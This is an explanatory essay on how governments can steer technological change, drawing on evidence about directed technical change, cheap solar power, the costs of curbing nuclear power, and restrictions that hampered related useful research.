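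To help protect against mirror organisms, researchers at two British universities have proposed detecting them by treating them with a fluorescent dye and measuring the twist of the light they give off, but have not tested the method (Nield 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*).

The campaign against mirror cells has so far persuaded scientists to give up a goal they could not have reached for many years, which is easier than giving up something they could do now. It will face a harder test if small laboratories become able to make a mirror cell, though by then scientists may have disapproved of the idea for decades.

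### Giving inventors a reason to change direction

Governments can also influence technology by changing what is profitable to invent. Economists call the result directed technical change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2012), sets out the best-known theory of it. In their model, scientists choose to improve either clean or dirty technologies, depending on which improvements will earn more. Those are usually improvements to the technology that already sells more. Each improvement makes the leading technology more attractive to work on, so more scientists join it and the other falls further behind.

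Suppose an invention is worth $10 for each car that uses it. If a country buys a million petrol cars and 10,000 electric cars a year, an invention for petrol cars is worth $10 million a year and one for electric cars only $100,000. Engineers will work on petrol cars even if electric cars have more room for improvement. But if a tax on petrol or a subsidy for electric cars lasts until both kinds sell equally well, engineers will have as much reason to work on electric cars as on petrol ones. If electric cars pull ahead, the government can end the tax or subsidy and engineers will go on improving these cars.

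How much intervention the model requires depends on how easily people can replace the dirty technology with the clean one:

- **If they can replace it easily,** a temporary tax and research subsidy can redirect innovation for good.
- **If they can replace it only with difficulty,** the government has to intervene permanently.
- **If they need both together,** the only way to avoid an environmental disaster is to stop long-run growth.

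The case for halting growth therefore depends partly on whether clean and dirty technologies can replace each other. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that waiting does harm, much as Collingridge warned, because the dirty technology gets further ahead and the later transition takes longer.

Aghion and colleagues (2016) tested the theory on cars in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They collected patents from about 3,400 companies and individual inventors in 80 countries and classed them as clean (such as those for electric and hybrid cars) or dirty (such as those for ordinary engines). Fuel taxes differ between countries and companies sell in different places, so the average fuel price in a company's markets varied from company to company. The researchers could therefore compare companies that had stronger or weaker reasons to save fuel in the same year.

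Companies facing a 10 per cent higher fuel price produced about 10 per cent more clean patents and about 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. A company that would otherwise have produced 20 clean and 100 dirty patents would produce about 22 and 94. This is a real shift towards clean technology, but dirty patents would still outnumber clean ones by more than four to one. Companies also tended to keep inventing the same kinds of technology as before, as the theory predicts. In a simulation, fuel prices had to rise by about 40 per cent for clean technology to overtake dirty technology within about fifteen years.

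These are estimates from past behaviour, not an experiment, and a patent may never lead to a car that anyone buys. But *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) reports a similar effect from a different policy, the European Union's carbon market. It compared companies covered by the market with similar companies outside it, and found that the market had raised low-carbon patenting by up to 10 per cent among the covered companies without reducing their other patents. Because the market covered so few of Europe's inventors, low-carbon patenting in Europe as a whole rose by only about 1 per cent.

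Higher fuel prices redirect research because buyers feel them immediately. A government could not redirect research towards pandemic protection in the same way, because the risk of a pandemic has no price to raise.

### How solar power became cheap

The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever shipped has doubled. At that rate, a panel costs about 11 per cent of its original price after ten doublings and about 1 per cent after twenty. In 2019 dollars, panels cost around $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019.

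At first hardly anyone except space agencies would pay for solar panels. The US government funded research after the oil crisis of 1973, and Japan subsidized rooftop panels in the 1990s. In 2000 Germany began to guarantee panel owners a high price for their electricity for 20 years, which other customers paid for through their bills. Chinese companies then built enormous factories to meet the demand.

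Cheaper solar panels sell better, so a steady relationship between sales and price does not prove that sales caused the price to fall. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) worked out how a panel's cost depended on factors such as the price of silicon, the size of the factory and the share of sunlight the panel converts. They then calculated how much each factor had contributed to a fall in cost of about 97 per cent between 1980 and 2012. Better efficiency and other results of research mattered most until 2001, and larger factories became more important afterwards. Trancik attributes about 60 per cent of the decline to policies that expanded the market.

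Solar power is strong evidence that governments can speed up a chosen technology. But it was an unusually good choice, because engineers had a working panel by 1954, customers could use panels in small numbers, and factories could make millions of identical copies. Governments have also supported clean technologies that are still expensive, such as hydrogen cars.

### What holding back nuclear power has cost

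Until about 1970, nuclear power plants became cheaper as engineers built more of them. Then costs in the United States rose sharply, and orders for new plants collapsed. AI Impacts blames regulation and public opposition, and reports that safety oversight multiplied American construction costs by ten. With fewer plants being built, engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

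Regulation was probably not the only cause of rising nuclear construction costs in the United States. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) examined five decades of American data and found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of reactor containment buildings. France kept building standard designs with strong government support, and its costs rose too, though by much less.

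Building fewer nuclear plants did harm mainly because people burned more coal, which fills the air with fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900. The estimate assumes that coal would otherwise have supplied nearly all of the electricity that nuclear plants produced, and it uses death rates from European research of about 29 per terawatt-hour for coal and 3 for gas.

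That figure depends heavily on what would have replaced nuclear power. If gas had replaced all of it, the same method would put the number of deaths prevented at only about 190,000. Sovacool and colleagues objected in a 2013 comment that the comparison should include renewable energy and greater efficiency. Their objection is strong for plants that countries might build now, but weaker for the 1970s and 1980s, when solar power was far too expensive to run a national grid.

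It is harder to estimate how many lives were lost because countries did not build more nuclear plants. Lang (2017) calculated in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* that up to 9.5 million deaths could have been avoided if costs had kept falling and construction had kept growing at their early rates. But early trends often end for other reasons, so that number is best treated as an extreme upper limit.

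Germany gives more direct evidence, because it closed existing nuclear plants. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, it shut eight of its 17 reactors, and it closed the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied the effects up to 2017 in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records and machine learning to predict how much each power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, then estimated how much extra pollution people had breathed and how many had died from it.

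The first version of the study, from 2019, estimated that closing the reactors caused about 1,100 deaths a year and cost $12 billion a year in total, with the deaths accounting for more than 70 per cent of that cost. The version published in 2022 gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but also concludes that the benefits of the closures would exceed the costs only if the risk of an accident were far greater than the evidence suggests.

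The World Health Organization estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. At 1,100 deaths a year, Germany's nuclear closures would have killed that many in less than four years. Other estimates for Chernobyl reach the tens of thousands because they include deaths from small doses across Europe, but the deaths attributed to German coal also come from small doses of pollution spread over many people.

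Defenders of the phase-out can reply that the calculation assumes Germany would have built just as much renewable energy without it. Many Germans supported paying for solar and wind power because it would replace nuclear power as well as coal, so Germany might have built less solar and wind if it had kept its reactors. If so, the true cost of the phase-out was lower, and without it German spending might not have made solar panels cheap as quickly for other countries. But Germany could have used the new solar and wind power to close coal plants first.

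Japan shut down nearly all its reactors after Fukushima and imported expensive fuel instead. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and estimated that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from cold in 21 large cities by 2014. They conclude that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

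Strict safety rules have also saved lives. The Chernobyl reactor lacked the strong containment building that Western regulators required, and such rules partly explain nuclear power's good safety record elsewhere. The evidence is therefore much stronger against closing safe, working plants than against regulating them. It also concerns a technology whose accidents humanity can survive. A delay that causes thousands of deaths could still be worthwhile if it prevented a real risk of extinction.

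### When restrictions reach useful relatives

Governments have sometimes managed to separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons, although the two share much of their physics and the same factory can enrich uranium for either. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and more than 20 of them have no nuclear weapons. International inspectors count the fuel to check that nobody diverts it. Opposition to nuclear power was less precise. As Nielsen observes, it raised costs so much that engineers barely explored some types of reactor, including perhaps safer ones, while Germany's reactor closures removed no warheads.

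Other restrictions have also hit useful technologies:

- **Psychedelic drugs.** Bans on recreational use drastically reduced research into the drugs, including their use as medicines, and it has only recently begun to recover.
- **Encryption.** To satisfy the American export rules, companies built deliberately weak codes into their software. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many websites into using them.
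- **Secret patents.** Orders that keep sensitive inventions secret also reduced later inventions based on them, even after officials lifted the orders, according to research that Sandberg cites.
- **Genetically modified crops.** Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that delays to a rice enriched with vitamin A had cost India at least 1.4 million years of healthy life. Early versions of the rice also had technical problems, so opposition may explain only part of the delay.

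A new American policy may become another example. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for the kinds of biological research the government considers most dangerous. Infectious disease specialists fear that it will also stop carefully regulated work that helps doctors prepare for outbreaks (Infection Control Today, *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026).

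Restrictions can also push researchers towards a substitute. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, which limited work on embryonic stem cells. Private companies and some states funded that work instead. Meanwhile the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka, who wanted to avoid using embryos, found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, using mouse cells in 2006 and human cells in 2007.

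### How far the technologies depended on each other

These cases contradict the claim that technologies are too intertwined to steer at all. People have separated nuclear electricity from nuclear weapons, and they plan to separate mirror molecules from mirror bacteria. Both separations are possible because the danger depends on a distinctive late step, such as enriching uranium far beyond what most reactors need or building a mirror cell. Kurzweil's "fine-grained" relinquishment relies on finding steps like these. Restrictions did more harm to useful work when they covered a whole field or everything that alarmed the public.

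Progress in one field often depends on progress in another. Solar panel makers learned from the computer chip industry how to work with silicon, and for years they bought its leftover material. Electric cars became practical thanks to lithium-ion batteries, which Sony first sold in 1991 to power video cameras. A careful funder in 1970 looking for technologies to protect the climate would hardly have listed chips or video cameras. Governments could speed up solar power by buying panels, but slowing electronics as a whole would probably have delayed both solar power and the electric car.
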